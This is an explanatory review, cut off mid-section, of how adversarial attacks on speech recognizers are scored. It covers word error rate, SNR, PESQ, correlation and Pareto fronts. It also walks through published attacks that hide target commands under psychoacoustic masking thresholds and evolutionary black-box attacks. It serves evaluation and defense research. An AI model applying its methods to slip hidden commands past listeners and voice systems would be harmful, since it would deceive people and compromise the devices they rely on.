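# Word error rate and audio similarity as joint measures of adversarial attacks on speech recognition

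## How an attack on a speech recognizer is scored

A speech recognizer turns recorded speech into text for uses such as voice commands, captioning and dictation. An adversarial attack alters a recording so that the recognizer transcribes it wrongly but a person still hears the original words. Researchers therefore score an attack by the transcription errors it causes and by how closely the altered recording matches the original.

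Most recognizers work in two steps, as Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022). The system first cuts the recording into short frames and measures each frame's energy at different frequencies. It then searches for the sequence of words that best fits those measurements, today usually with a neural network trained on many hours of transcribed speech. An attacker makes a small, well-chosen change to the sound so that this search returns different words.

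An attacker adds a perturbation d to the original recording x, a list of sound samples, so that the recognizer receives x + d. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey, describes two versions of the attacker's problem. In an untargeted attack, any wrong transcript will do, and the attacker looks for a d that moves the output as far as possible from the true text. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a text in advance and looks for a d that brings the output as close to it as possible. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, consider untargeted attacks fairly easy and targeted ones the greater threat, since a false command can unlock a door. Wu and Rajan (2022), in *Catch Me If You Can*, chose untargeted attacks because they wanted a fast method that works on many recognizers.

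Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the recognizer's internals and can compute how each sound sample affects the output, while a black-box attacker can only submit recordings and read the resulting transcripts. The distinction is not always strict in practice. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) describes its attack as black-box, although the attack uses the scores that the recognizer gives to each letter before it settles on a text. The scoring is the same for both kinds of attack because it needs only the two recordings and the transcripts.

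### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with a reference text. It rests on the smallest number of edits that turn one into the other, where an edit is a substituted word (S), a deleted word (D) or an inserted word (I). If the reference has N words, then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

and most authors multiply the result by 100 to get a percentage.

If someone says "open the garage at nine" and the recognizer outputs "open a garage nine", it has substituted "a" for "the" and deleted "at". Two errors in a five-word reference give a WER of 2/5, or 40%. If it instead outputs "hope in the car raj at nine to night", it has substituted "hope" for "open" and "car" for "garage", and inserted "in", "raj", "to" and "night". These six errors give a WER of 6/5, or 120%. WER can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain any number of extra words while the reference length, N, stays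 fixed.

Whether a high or low WER is good for the attacker depends on which text is used as the reference. Olivier and Raj (2022) state the usual convention in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. For an untargeted attack, the reference is the true text, so a higher WER means a stronger attack. For a targeted attack, the reference is the attacker's chosen text, so a lower WER means a stronger attack, and 0% is complete success. Suppose the attacker in the example wants the recognizer to output "cancel the alarm". Three possible transcripts score as follows.

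| Transcript | WER against the true text | WER against the chosen text |
|---|---|---|
| open the garage at nine | 0% | 133% |
| hope in the car raj at nine to night | 120% | 267% |
| cancel the alarm | 80% | 0% |

The top row shows a failed attack. It scores above 100% against the chosen text because the true sentence is longer than "cancel the alarm" and its extra words count as insertions. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that this happens especially with unsuccessful targeted attacks. The bottom row shows a perfect targeted attack, but it scores lower against the true text than the garbled transcript above it because WER counts word errors regardless of meaning.

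Figures in the literature are easy to misread when the reference goes unstated, and some authors report both. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) does so for targeted attacks, and caps WER at 100% so that a few long, rambling transcripts cannot dominate an average. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, go a step further and convert WER into two success rates that both run from 0 to 1 and both rise as the attack improves:

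targeted success = max(1 − WER against the chosen text, 0)

untargeted success = min(WER against the true text, 1)

Untargeted and targeted success can differ widely for the same attack. The researchers used a few recognizers to build altered recordings, then played the same files to others. On one of these, WavLM-Base, the attack reached 100% untargeted success but only 21.7% targeted success. The transcript was completely wrong, but it was still far from the sentence the attackers wanted.

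A recognizer also makes mistakes when nobody attacks it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, list rough error rates for good systems around 2023–24: 1.4% on clean recordings of English audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. A WER of 25% would thus be a serious result on an audiobook and no result at all on a dinner party. The usual remedy is to subtract. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports the change in WER alongside the absolute figure:

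ΔWER = WER(attacked) − WER(clean)

Correcting for errors on clean speech can lower an attack's score considerably. M-CTC-Large, one of the recognizers that Olivier and colleagues tested, had an untargeted success rate of 76.4% under attack, but its WER on clean speech was already 21.7%, so the attack accounts for roughly 55 points.

The same problem arises when researchers count successful attacks instead of averaging errors. Wu and Rajan call an attack successful if it produces any WER above zero relative to the original transcription. This rule is safe if "original transcription" means the recognizer's own output on the unaltered file, but poor if it means the true text. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) tested a recognizer with a WER of only 2.04% on clean audiobook speech and found at least one error in 25.5% of the sentences. If the true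 text were the reference, those sentences would count as successful attacks before anyone had altered the audio. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) avoids this by counting the share of recordings on which WER rises by at least a set amount.

### Similarity scores

Word error rate is by far the most common measure of an attack's effect on the transcript. But researchers use about six families of scores for audio similarity, and these measure rather different things.

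The simplest is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the size of the original with the size of the perturbation:

SNR = 20 log10(||x|| / ||d||)

The double bars stand for the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared samples. SNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a quieter perturbation. SNR is 20 dB if the perturbation has a tenth of the original's amplitude, and 40 dB if it has a hundredth. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and below zero the perturbation is stronger than the speech. An equivalent formula is 10 log10(||x||² / ||d||²). Olivier and Raj take 20 dB as a noise level that does not disturb understanding and 30 to 40 dB as imperceptible, but they warn that both thresholds are approximate.

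SNR treats the recording as one block. Speech is uneven, though, and noise that disappears under a loud vowel can be obvious in a pause. Segmental SNR deals with this by cutting the recording into K short segments, computing the ratio in each and averaging the results:

segmental SNR = (1/K) × Σ 10 log10(||x_k||² / ||d_k||²)

where x_k and d_k are the parts of the original and of the perturbation that fall in segment k. Eisenhofer and colleagues use segments of 16 milliseconds. A made-up recording with just two segments shows the difference. Let the perturbation have the same power throughout, and let the speech have 10,000 times that power in the first segment and exactly that power in the second. The segments score 40 dB and 0 dB, so segmental SNR is 20 dB. Ordinary SNR pools the power first and comes out at 37 dB, because the loud segment swamps the quiet one. Pizarro and colleagues prefer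 the segmental version on the ground that it follows human hearing more closely.

Another option is the correlation between the original and the altered recording, which is 1 when the two waveforms have the same shape and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Taori and colleagues report an average of 94.6% for their attack. That sounds very close, but correlation is a forgiving scale. If the perturbation is itself unrelated to the speech, then

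correlation = 1 / √(1 + ||d||² / ||x||²)

and a correlation of 94.6% corresponds to an SNR of only about 9 dB, well short of the 20 dB that Olivier and Raj regard as acceptable. A perturbation at 20 dB would give 99.5%. Correlation also ignores volume. Halving the loudness of a recording leaves its correlation with the original at 1, while SNR drops to 6 dB, since the "perturbation" is then half of the signal.

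SNR and correlation compare waveforms without modeling the ear. PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) includes such a model. It compares the altered recording with the original and predicts how listeners would rate the altered one's quality, on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5. Wu and Rajan use PESQ as their similarity score and treat anything above 3.0 as good. The measure comes from telephone engineering. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standard *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) covers narrow-band telephone networks and the codecs that compress speech for them. The ITU deleted the standard as out of date in January 2024 and now refers readers to its successor, P.863, or POLQA. Only some attack studies have switched. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, use POLQA together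 with ESTOI, which estimates how intelligible the speech is rather than how pleasant it sounds.

No-reference quality predictors, such as DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS, estimate the rating that listeners would give a recording without comparing it to the original. They are convenient when an attack regenerates the whole recording, because the new waveform may line up badly with the old one even if the two sound alike. However, they do not measure similarity, so a crisp studio recording of a different person saying a different sentence would score very well. Makarov and colleagues use one such predictor, DistillMOS, to judge whether the output of an attacked system sounds like decent speech, but not to measure how much the attacker changed the input.

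The most direct method is a listening test, in which people hear recordings and rate their quality, say whether two clips differ, or write down the words. Eisenhofer and colleagues had 355 participants rate altered and unaltered clips because they considered segmental SNR only an approximation of perceived noise. Listening tests are expensive and slow, so most studies rely on computed scores, which may not match what people hear.

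| Score | Needs the original? | Scale | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR, segmental SNR | yes | decibels, no fixed limits | higher |
| Correlation | yes | −1 to 1 | higher |
| PESQ | yes | −0.5 to 4.5 | higher |
| No-reference predictor | no | usually 1 to 5 | higher |
| Listening test | depends on the question | depends on the question | closer to the original |

### Two useless attacks

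Ranking attacks by word error rate or audio similarity alone doesn't work, as two easy attacks show.

Suppose the first attacker replaces the speech with equally loud noise. The recognizer outputs either no words or words that were never spoken, so WER is about 100% or higher. The attack is worthless because anyone who plays the file hears noise, yet by WER alone it is an excellent untargeted attack. The similarity scores reveal the problem. Correlation with the original audio is about zero, and SNR is about −3 dB because the perturbation has to cancel the speech as well as add the noise.

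The second attacker returns the file unchanged. The perturbation is zero, so the file gets the best possible similarity scores, with infinite SNR, a correlation of exactly 1 and the maximum PESQ. But ΔWER is also zero, so the attack has had no effect on the recognizer's accuracy.

A targeted attack can also score well on WER and still be useless. As Eisenhofer and colleagues point out, an attacker with full control of the input can always replace it with a plain recording of the desired command. WER against the chosen text is then as low as the recognizer allows, but every listener hears the command.

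Real attacks can come close to these extremes. Makarov and colleagues attacked speech enhancers, which remove background noise from recordings, and tried to turn the cleaned-up speech into a different sentence. They ran speech recognizers on the output to check whether the attack had worked. With no limit on the perturbation, WER against the chosen sentence was 2%, but SNR was −2.9 dB, which means the perturbation had nearly twice the power of the original recording. Under the tightest limit they tried, the perturbation was much quieter, with an SNR of 32.5 dB, but WER rose to 117% and the attack failed.

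Even far from the extremes, one measure alone leaves out too much. Pizarro and colleagues ran the same targeted attack on 100 recordings against several recognizers. The attack reached a WER of exactly 0% against both a recognizer built on the Transformer, a common type of neural network, and one with an older recurrent design. Segmental SNR was 28.4 dB for the Transformer and 13.3 dB for the recurrent design. WER does not reflect this 15 dB difference, which is a factor of about thirty in relative power. SNR, in turn, measures the amount of noise but not its effect. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), OpenAI's recognizer Whisper handled random white noise considerably better than comparable systems did, but had no such advantage against noise shaped by an untargeted attack.

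### Dominance and the Pareto front

If one attack sounds closer to the original audio than another and also causes more errors, it is the better attack, however the two measures are weighted. More generally, one attack dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attacks that no other attack in the comparison dominates.

Take five invented untargeted attacks, with PESQ as the similarity score.

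| Attack | Similarity (PESQ) | WER |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 20% |
| B | 3.6 | 45% |
| C | 3.3 | 40% |
| D | 2.5 | 80% |
| E | 2.5 | 60% |

B dominates C because it has both higher similarity and higher WER. D dominates E because they tie on similarity and D has the higher WER. The front is A, B and D, since A has the highest similarity, D has the highest WER, and B has a higher WER than A and higher similarity than D. For a longer list, the quick method is to sort the attacks from most to least similar, putting the higher WER first in ties, then keep each attack whose WER exceeds every WER earlier in the list. The same method works for targeted attacks with the WER comparisons reversed, since a lower WER is better there.

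Adding the two measures into a single score would require an exchange rate between them, and the winner depends on the rate. D ranks first if one point of PESQ is worth 25 points of WER, B if it is worth 35, and A if it is worth 50. There is no agreed rate, and a thief who needs one command to pass unnoticed would choose a different one from someone who wants to make a day of recordings unsearchable. C and E, however, lose at every rate that gives both measures some weight. The front excludes these two and leaves the rest unranked.

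Whether an attack is on the front depends on which other attacks it is compared with. Adding an attack F with a PESQ of 3.7 and a WER of 85% would dominate B, C, D and E and shrink the front to A and F, though nothing about B or D has changed. The front also depends on the similarity score. An attack that mainly lowers the volume would look perfect by correlation but poor by SNR, so it could be on the front under one score and not the other. Each point can stand for a whole method, with its average scores, or for a single altered recording. Wu and Rajan, who describe WER and similarity as "often conflicting", plot single recordings, so one method can have many points on the front and many behind it.

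Finally, an attack can be on the front and still be useless. Suppose we add the two useless attacks to the original five. One is the unchanged file, with a PESQ of 4.5 and no new errors, and the other is pure noise, with a PESQ of perhaps 1.0 and a WER of 105%. No attack has a higher PESQ than the unchanged file or a higher WER than the noise, so neither is dominated, and both join A, B and D on the front.

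## Why the two measures conflict: hiding commands under the hearing threshold, 2018

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, measured how much attack strength an attacker loses by making the perturbation less audible. Their white-box targeted attack made Kaldi, an open-source recognizer then popular with researchers, transcribe a recording as a sentence they chose, such as "I am a space invader coming for you". They steered the perturbation toward places where people would not hear it, and measured how well the attack worked as they made this requirement stricter.

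### Masking, lambda and phi

At every frequency, people can't hear sounds below a certain level, even in a silent room. A loud sound raises that level for other sounds close to it in frequency, an effect called masking. For example, a 60 dB tone at 1 kHz hides quieter tones around 1 kHz that would be easy to hear alone. Masking also continues after the loud sound stops. Eisenhofer and colleagues explain that hearing takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover, and a soft sound at the same frequency can go unnoticed until then. MP3 compression uses these effects to discard parts of a recording that listeners would not miss. Schönherr and colleagues used the hearing model from MP3 to find where they could add sound to a recording.

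The model divides a recording into short time frames t and narrow frequency bands k, and gives a masking threshold H(t,k) in decibels for each cell of this grid. Let D(t,k) be the level of the perturbation in the same cell. A perfectly hidden perturbation would have D(t,k) ≤ H(t,k) everywhere. The researchers found this too tight and relaxed it by a fixed number of decibels, lambda (λ):

D(t,k) ≤ H(t,k) + λ

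At λ = 0, the perturbation should stay under the hearing threshold in every cell. At λ = 20, it may exceed the threshold by 20 dB, a factor of ten in amplitude.

The limit is softer than the formula suggests. The attack builds up the perturbation in many small steps. In each step the algorithm scales down the change in cells with little room left, and makes no change in cells already over the limit. But a change in one cell spills into its neighbors, so some noise exceeds the limit anyway. The researchers therefore needed a separate measure of how much noise ended up above the threshold, which they called phi (φ). For T frames and N frequency bands,

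φ = (1 / (T × N)) × Σ max(D(t,k) − H(t,k), 0)

A lower φ is better for the attacker. If the perturbation exceeds the hearing threshold by 12 dB and 8 dB in two cells and stays below it in two others, φ is 20/4, or 5 dB. φ would also be 5 dB if the perturbation exceeded the threshold by 20 dB in one cell and stayed below it in the other three, so φ cannot distinguish a faint hiss from a short, loud click.

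The original paper reverses the difference to H − D and sums the positive values, which, taken literally, would add up the unused room under the threshold. The accompanying text makes clear that the researchers meant the excess over the threshold, as in the formula above. Makarov and colleagues, who later adapted the method to attack speech enhancers, state that a negative H − D means the perturbation has crossed the threshold.

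### The price of hiding

Schönherr and colleagues ran the attack on 72 recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, using the same target sentence for each. They calculated WER against that sentence, so lower values on both measures are better for the attacker.

| λ | WER, 500 steps | φ, 500 steps | WER, 1,000 steps | φ, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 2.14% | 10.11 dB | 1.79% | 10.80 dB |
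| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB | 3.93% | 7.42 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB | 5.00% | 7.54 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB | 7.50% | 6.85 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB | 22.32% | 6.46 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB | 76.96% | 5.72 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB | 128.93% | 3.61 dB |

At 1,000 steps, going from no limit to a limit of 50 dB lowers φ by 3.4 dB and raises WER by only about two points. Tightening the limit further to 30 dB adds less than four more points. Below 30 dB, WER rises much faster. Going from 30 to 20 dB adds 15 points and lowers φ by only 0.4 dB, while going from 20 to 10 dB adds 55 points and lowers φ by only 0.7 dB. The researchers chose 20 dB as a good compromise for most of their other tests.

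The last step, from 10 to 0 dB, adds 52 points to the WER, but this increase is hard to interpret. When an attack fails and the recognizer returns the original sentence, WER depends mostly on that sentence's length. The same attack on music, which contains no original speech to transcribe, reached a WER of only 77.60% at 0 dB.

The point at which the attack's success drops sharply also depends on the task. In another test, the researchers chose target sentences at random, excluded pairs that would have required too many speech sounds per second, and let the attack run for up to 5,000 steps. At each of the three settings they tried, including λ = 0, the attack failed in at most 9 of 100 runs. A strict masking limit therefore made the attack slower and less reliable, but rarely impossible.

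### Why the best attack needs room

A simple argument explains why the two measures conflict in general. Let c(d) be the size of a perturbation d on whatever scale limits the attacker, and let W(d) be the WER of the altered recording against the chosen text. With a distortion budget B, the attacker can use any perturbation in the set

S(B) = {d : c(d) ≤ B}

and the best result within reach is

W\*(B) = min W(d) over all d in S(B)

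Now compare a small budget B₁ with a larger one, B₂. Every perturbation that fits the small budget also fits the larger one, so S(B₁) is contained in S(B₂). A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, and therefore

W\*(B₂) ≤ W\*(B₁)

For an untargeted attack, the minimum becomes a maximum and the inequality reverses. In both cases, a larger budget never worsens the best achievable result. This holds regardless of how the recognizer or human hearing works.

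The two ends of the curve are the useless attacks described earlier. One is the unchanged file, which leaves WER high, and the other is a plain recording of the chosen sentence, which brings WER close to zero. Somewhere between them, lowering WER must require more distortion. The recognizer, the recording and the sentence determine where this happens and how abruptly, so it can only be found by experiment.

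*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, uses the argument to check attacks. If an attack's success rate ever falls when it is allowed to distort the input more, the attack is probably flawed. The check is useful because the inequality is guaranteed only for the best possible attack. A real algorithm seldom finds the best perturbation within the budget, so it may not do better when the budget grows.

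A looser limit on the perturbation sometimes gives a worse result. On music, Schönherr and colleagues' attack had a WER of 9.55% at λ = 40 and 10.07% at the looser λ = 50 after 1,000 steps. Makarov and colleagues held λ at 20 dB and varied a cap on the perturbation's total energy. WER fell from 117% to 17% as they raised the cap, then rose to 23% when they removed it. Both reversals are small, and the second is well within the spread between recordings.

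*Hearing the Unspoken* compares two untargeted attacks at the same SNR of 20 dB. One works on live speech and has received only the first few seconds when it must start generating a perturbation. The other uses the complete recording and the true transcript, and could in principle have chosen any perturbation that the live attack produced. Yet the live attack caused more errors in every test without a processing delay. The researchers included the second attack as an upper bound, but it was only one algorithm's result. A better search with the same information would have matched or beaten the live attack.

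### Moving along the curve and improving on it

Real attacks fall short of the best possible one, so an attacker can sometimes improve both measures at once. Schönherr and colleagues built up their attack in stages, each with 500 steps, and the stages show both joint improvements and trade-offs between the measures.

| Version of the attack | WER | φ |
|---|---|---|
| No masking limit, simple timing | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
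| Masking limit at λ = 20, simple timing | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Masking limit at λ = 20, fitted timing | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

Adding the masking limit made the noise less audible but raised WER by 63 points, so neither version dominates the other. Changing the timing improved both numbers. The target sentence requires a certain series of speech sounds, but these can come faster or slower. The simple version gave every sound an equal share of the recording. The fitted version used forced alignment, a standard speech recognition tool, to place each sound where the original audio suited it best. The attack then needed smaller changes to the audio, and it came closer to the target with less audible noise. The version with fitted timing therefore dominates the one without it at λ = 20. The benefit disappeared at λ = 0, where WER was very high with either timing.

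Changing the number of steps, in contrast, mostly moves the attack along the curve. Doubling it from 500 to 1,000 at λ = 20 lowers WER from 36.43% to 22.32% but raises φ from 5.49 to 6.46 dB, since every step can add noise. Loosening the limit to 30 dB and staying at 500 steps works better on both measures, giving 16.43% and 5.88 dB. Of the fourteen settings in the larger table, the four with 1,000 steps and a λ of 10, 20, 30 or 40 dB are dominated by other settings. This fits the researchers' advice to raise λ before adding steps. The 1,000-step column, read alone, therefore exaggerates the trade-off involved in hiding commands.

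Measuring how much room for improvement is left requires the best possible curve, which nobody can compute for a large neural network. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) estimated this curve for image classifiers by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks and keeping, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any of them found. Together, these perturbations form the curve of an imaginary best attack. The benchmark then scores each real attack from 0 to 1 by how close its own curve comes to this one. An attack cannot raise its score just by using a larger budget, because the score covers the whole range of budgets. The reference curve is still only an estimate, and a new attack can improve it.

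### Where SNR and phi disagree

Schönherr and colleagues rejected SNR as a measure of audible noise because it counts all noise equally. They instead used φ, which excludes noise that the speech masks.

They nevertheless reported SNR to compare their attack with CommanderSong, an earlier attack on Kaldi for which SNR was the only published similarity score. The best setting differs between the two measures.

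| λ | SNR (higher is better) | φ, speech, 500 steps (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 15.88 dB | 10.11 dB |
| 40 dB | 17.93 dB | 6.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 21.76 dB | 5.49 dB |
| 0 dB | 19.38 dB | 3.05 dB |

Both φ and SNR improve as λ falls to 20. From there to λ = 0, φ improves by another 2.4 dB, but SNR worsens by the same amount, or about 1.7 times as much noise power. Total noise can increase while the amount above the hearing threshold decreases if the extra noise sits under loud parts of the speech. A strict limit also tends to require more steps, and so more noise in total.

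However, the researchers computed φ over all samples but SNR only over successful attacks, and at λ = 0 the successes may be the easy cases. A later experiment by the same group suggests how much this can matter. Eisenhofer and colleagues ran the attack on 50 recordings. Without a masking limit, it succeeded on all of them, with an average segmental SNR of 5.80 dB. With the limit, it succeeded on 17, which were much cleaner on average, at 13.48 dB. When they tried several step sizes and kept the least noisy success for each recording, the number of successes rose to 37 and the average fell to 8.71 dB. The original 17 cannot have become noisier under this rule, so the 20 new ones must average below 5 dB, which by this measure is no cleaner than the attack without a masking limit.

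Schönherr and colleagues also had 22 people write down what they heard. Their WER against the original sentences was 12.59% for unaltered recordings and 12.61% for altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden commands. In a second test, they analyzed ratings from 27 people who compared altered clips of speech, music and birdsong with the originals. Clips made without a masking limit scored clearly worst. Among the others, λ = 0 dB had a slightly higher average than 20 or 40 dB, but only its lead over 40 dB was statistically significant. That order agrees with φ rather than SNR, though the evidence for ranking 0 dB above 20 dB is weak. Most listeners still rated the originals above the altered clips, so the alterations were hard to notice but still audible.

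### Later uses of the masking threshold

Other groups, including Qin and colleagues in 2019, soon built masking into their own attacks, and researchers later applied it to black-box attacks. The trade-off between errors and audibility remained. In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) played altered recordings through a loudspeaker to a microphone across the room. In one setup, the masking limit raised segmental SNR from 7.6 to 11.5 dB, but WER against the target rose from 42.2% to 70.0% and the number of perfect transcripts fell from five of 20 recordings to none. They point out that segmental SNR, too, counts inaudible noise, so the reduction in audible noise was probably larger than 4 dB.

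A stricter limit does not always improve the sound. Makarov and colleagues held the energy cap constant in their attack on speech enhancers and tightened the limit λ from 20 to 0 dB. WER against the target rose from 20% to 137%, SNR fell from 12.9 to 7.9 dB, and POLQA, which models human hearing, fell from 3.19 to 2.55. These are averages over all 100 pairs of recordings, so selecting easy cases cannot explain them. The stricter setting did worse on the measures they reported, perhaps because a failing attack keeps making large changes wherever the limit allows them.

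Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, replaced the limit with a penalty for noise above the threshold. They sought a single perturbation that would disrupt any recording, and counted an attack as successful if at least half of the characters were transcribed wrongly. A heavy penalty improved the quality predicted by NISQA, which needs no reference recording, but sharply reduced the success rate. The penalty had little effect at the weight they chose. Removing it changed the success rate from 85.6% to 86.0% and predicted quality from 1.632 to 1.625. At an SNR of about −7 dB, the perturbation had five times the power of the speech, which is far too much for the speech to mask.

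Eisenhofer and colleagues used masking as a defense by removing everything below the masking threshold before the recording reached the recognizer. They also trained the recognizer on speech filtered in the same way. The 2018 attack then failed completely, because the filter deleted the part of the signal it relied on. An attacker who knew about the filter could still succeed on all 50 recordings, but with an average segmental SNR of 3.36 dB, compared with 8.71 dB for the hidden attack on the ordinary recognizer. WER on clean speech rose only from 5.90% to 6.10%. When they also removed sounds up to 14 dB above the threshold, no attack succeeded, and WER on clean speech rose to 7.83%.

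Despite these results, researchers still use SNR to limit the noise an attack can add. *Hearing the Unspoken* cites the 2018 study for the point that simple limits on the size of each sound sample match human hearing poorly, and then adopts a limit of 20 dB SNR. This limit makes attacks easy to compare at equal noise power, but SNR does not measure whether an attacker has put the noise where speech covers it.

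## Treating errors and similarity as two goals of one search: the evolutionary attack of Khare and colleagues

Schönherr and colleagues chose a masking limit before each run, and each run gave one compromise between errors and audible noise. They had to repeat the attack at seven settings to see how one changed with the other. In the same year, Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, tried to avoid fixing the compromise in advance. Their attack maintains a population of altered recordings and gives each one separate scores for its transcript and its sound, which are never added together. As far as they knew, nobody had done this for speech before.

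Earlier evolutionary attacks ranked candidates by the transcript alone. Taori and colleagues, for example, scored each recording only by how well it matched the target text. They limited audible noise with a fixed filter that kept new noise above 7 kHz, where hearing is less sensitive. They measured similarity after the search had ended.

### What a weighted sum decides in advance

The usual way to pursue two goals is to add them up, as Ishida and Ono (2020), in *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, note. For an untargeted attack, this gives

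score = errors − w × distortion

and the search looks for the recording with the highest score. The weight w is the exchange rate discussed in the first section, and the attacker has to set it before the search begins. The winner is always on the Pareto front as long as w is positive, because any recording that dominated it would score even higher. But the search returns only one member of the front, and w determines which.

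Srinivas and Deb, in *Multiobjective Optimization Using Nondominated Sorting in Genetic Algorithms*, illustrate this with two quantities to minimize, x² and (x − 2)². The first is smallest at x = 0 and the second at x = 2, and every value in between is on the front. If the first has weight v and the second 1 − v, the sum is smallest at x = 2(1 − v). Equal weights give x = 1, and v = 0.9 gives x = 0.2. Simple algebra gives the result of each weight here, but with a speech recognizer, the attacker has to choose the weight without knowing which compromises exist. The attacker can instead run the search many times with different weights and hope that each run finds a different point.

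Even that can miss part of the front. Take three invented recordings.

| Recording | Word errors | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | 4 |
| R | 6 | 6 |

None dominates another, so all three are on the front. P has the highest score if w is above 1, and R if w is below 1. Q beats P only if w is below 2/3 and beats R only if w is above 3/2, so it never has the highest score. Yet an attacker who could tolerate a distortion of 5 would want Q, and a search that keeps errors and distortion separate can find it.

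### How the search keeps its options open

A genetic algorithm improves a population over many rounds by combining and randomly changing its better members. Khare and colleagues scored each candidate by the edit distance between transcripts and by the distance between the two recordings' mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact description of the sound spectrum in short frames. Because there were two scores, they ranked candidates by dominance rather than by a single number. They carried the best 30 into the next round, for up to 50 rounds. According to the 2025 survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, their framework used two established algorithms, MOGA and NSGA-II.

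Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced NSGA-II in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. Its first component is non-dominated sorting. The algorithm gives rank 1 to every candidate that no other dominates. It sets this group aside, gives rank 2 to the non-dominated candidates among the rest, and continues until every candidate has a rank. Among the five invented attacks in the first section, A, B and D have rank 1. With those removed, neither C nor E dominates the other, so both have rank 2.

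The next generation takes all of rank 1, then all of rank 2, and so on until a rank no longer fits. Parents and offspring compete together, so a good candidate does not disappear just because its offspring are worse.

To choose within the group that does not fit, the algorithm uses crowding distance, which measures how isolated a candidate is. For each score, it divides the gap between the candidate's two neighbors in the group by the score's full range. It then adds the results. The candidates at the two ends get an infinite distance, so they rank first.

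Suppose we add an attack G, with a PESQ of 3.5 and a WER of 50%, to A, B and D. G is very close to B, which has a PESQ of 3.6 and a WER of 45%. B's neighbors are A and G, so its crowding distance is 0.7/1.7 + 30/60, or about 0.91. G's neighbors are B and D, so its distance is 1.1/1.7 + 35/60, or about 1.23. If there is room for only three attacks, the algorithm keeps A, D and G and drops B. Without such a rule, the population could fill up with attacks that have nearly the same PESQ and WER.

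### One recording from the front

At the end of the search, the attacker has a set of recordings, from quiet ones with few errors to noisy ones with many. Khare and colleagues reported only one recording per clip. When several tied on dominance, they chose one at random. But elsewhere in the paper, they call the recording nearest the bend in the front the best solution, and their pseudocode takes the first in the ranking.

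The published result is therefore an average over one recording from each clip's front. It does not show how many errors the attack could cause at a stricter noise level, although the search may well have produced the recordings needed to measure this. Choosing at random also gives up the main advantage over a weighted sum, which is that the attacker can look at the available compromises before choosing.

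The search also computed the Pareto front from different scores than the published ones. It minimized the distance between spectral descriptions, but the published similarity figures are correlations between recordings. A recording on the front may therefore be dominated by another when similarity is measured by correlation.

### Error rates above 500%

The researchers attacked 100 clips of about six words each from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings. The 2018 version of the paper tested DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer from Mozilla. The version presented at the Interspeech conference, *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems Using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2019), also tested Kaldi.

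They give the untargeted attack's WER as 5.4 on DeepSpeech and 4.68 on Kaldi. As a rate, 5.4 would mean 540%, or about 32 errors in a six-word sentence. Their printed examples have far fewer errors. DeepSpeech transcribed an altered recording of "follow the instruction here" as "all of these shapes", which is four errors in four words, or a WER of 100%. The researchers explain 5.4 as five or six edits needed to recover the original text. Their formula for WER divides by the length of the reference, but the published values appear to be counts of wrong words. Dividing them by six gives more plausible rates.

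| Transcripts | Published "WER" | Errors per word, at six words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech, unaltered clips | 0.5 | 8% |
| DeepSpeech, untargeted attack | 5.4 | 90% |
| Kaldi, untargeted attack | 4.68 | 78% |
| DeepSpeech, targeted attack, against the chosen text | 2.14 | 36% |
| Listeners, altered clips | 1.5 | 25% |

The targeted rate is the least certain because some of the chosen texts, including the printed example "a cat", were shorter than six words.

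On this reading, the untargeted attack raised DeepSpeech's WER by about 82 points, which is still a strong attack. The 2019 abstract instead gives an increase of up to 980%. This is the relative change from 0.5 to 5.4, but it is easy to mistake for a WER.

If the final sets had been spread evenly from zero to six errors, random picks would have averaged about three. The average of 5.4 suggests that the sets clustered at the high-error end, or that the choice favored recordings with many errors.

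### What a correlation of 0.98 sounds like

Khare and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 with the original audio for untargeted attacks and 0.97 for targeted ones, and call the recordings extremely similar. Converting these correlations to SNR makes the recordings look less similar.

In terms of SNR, the first section's formula for the correlation r is

r = 1 / √(1 + 10^(−SNR/10))

and, solving for SNR,

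SNR = 10 log10(r² / (1 − r²))

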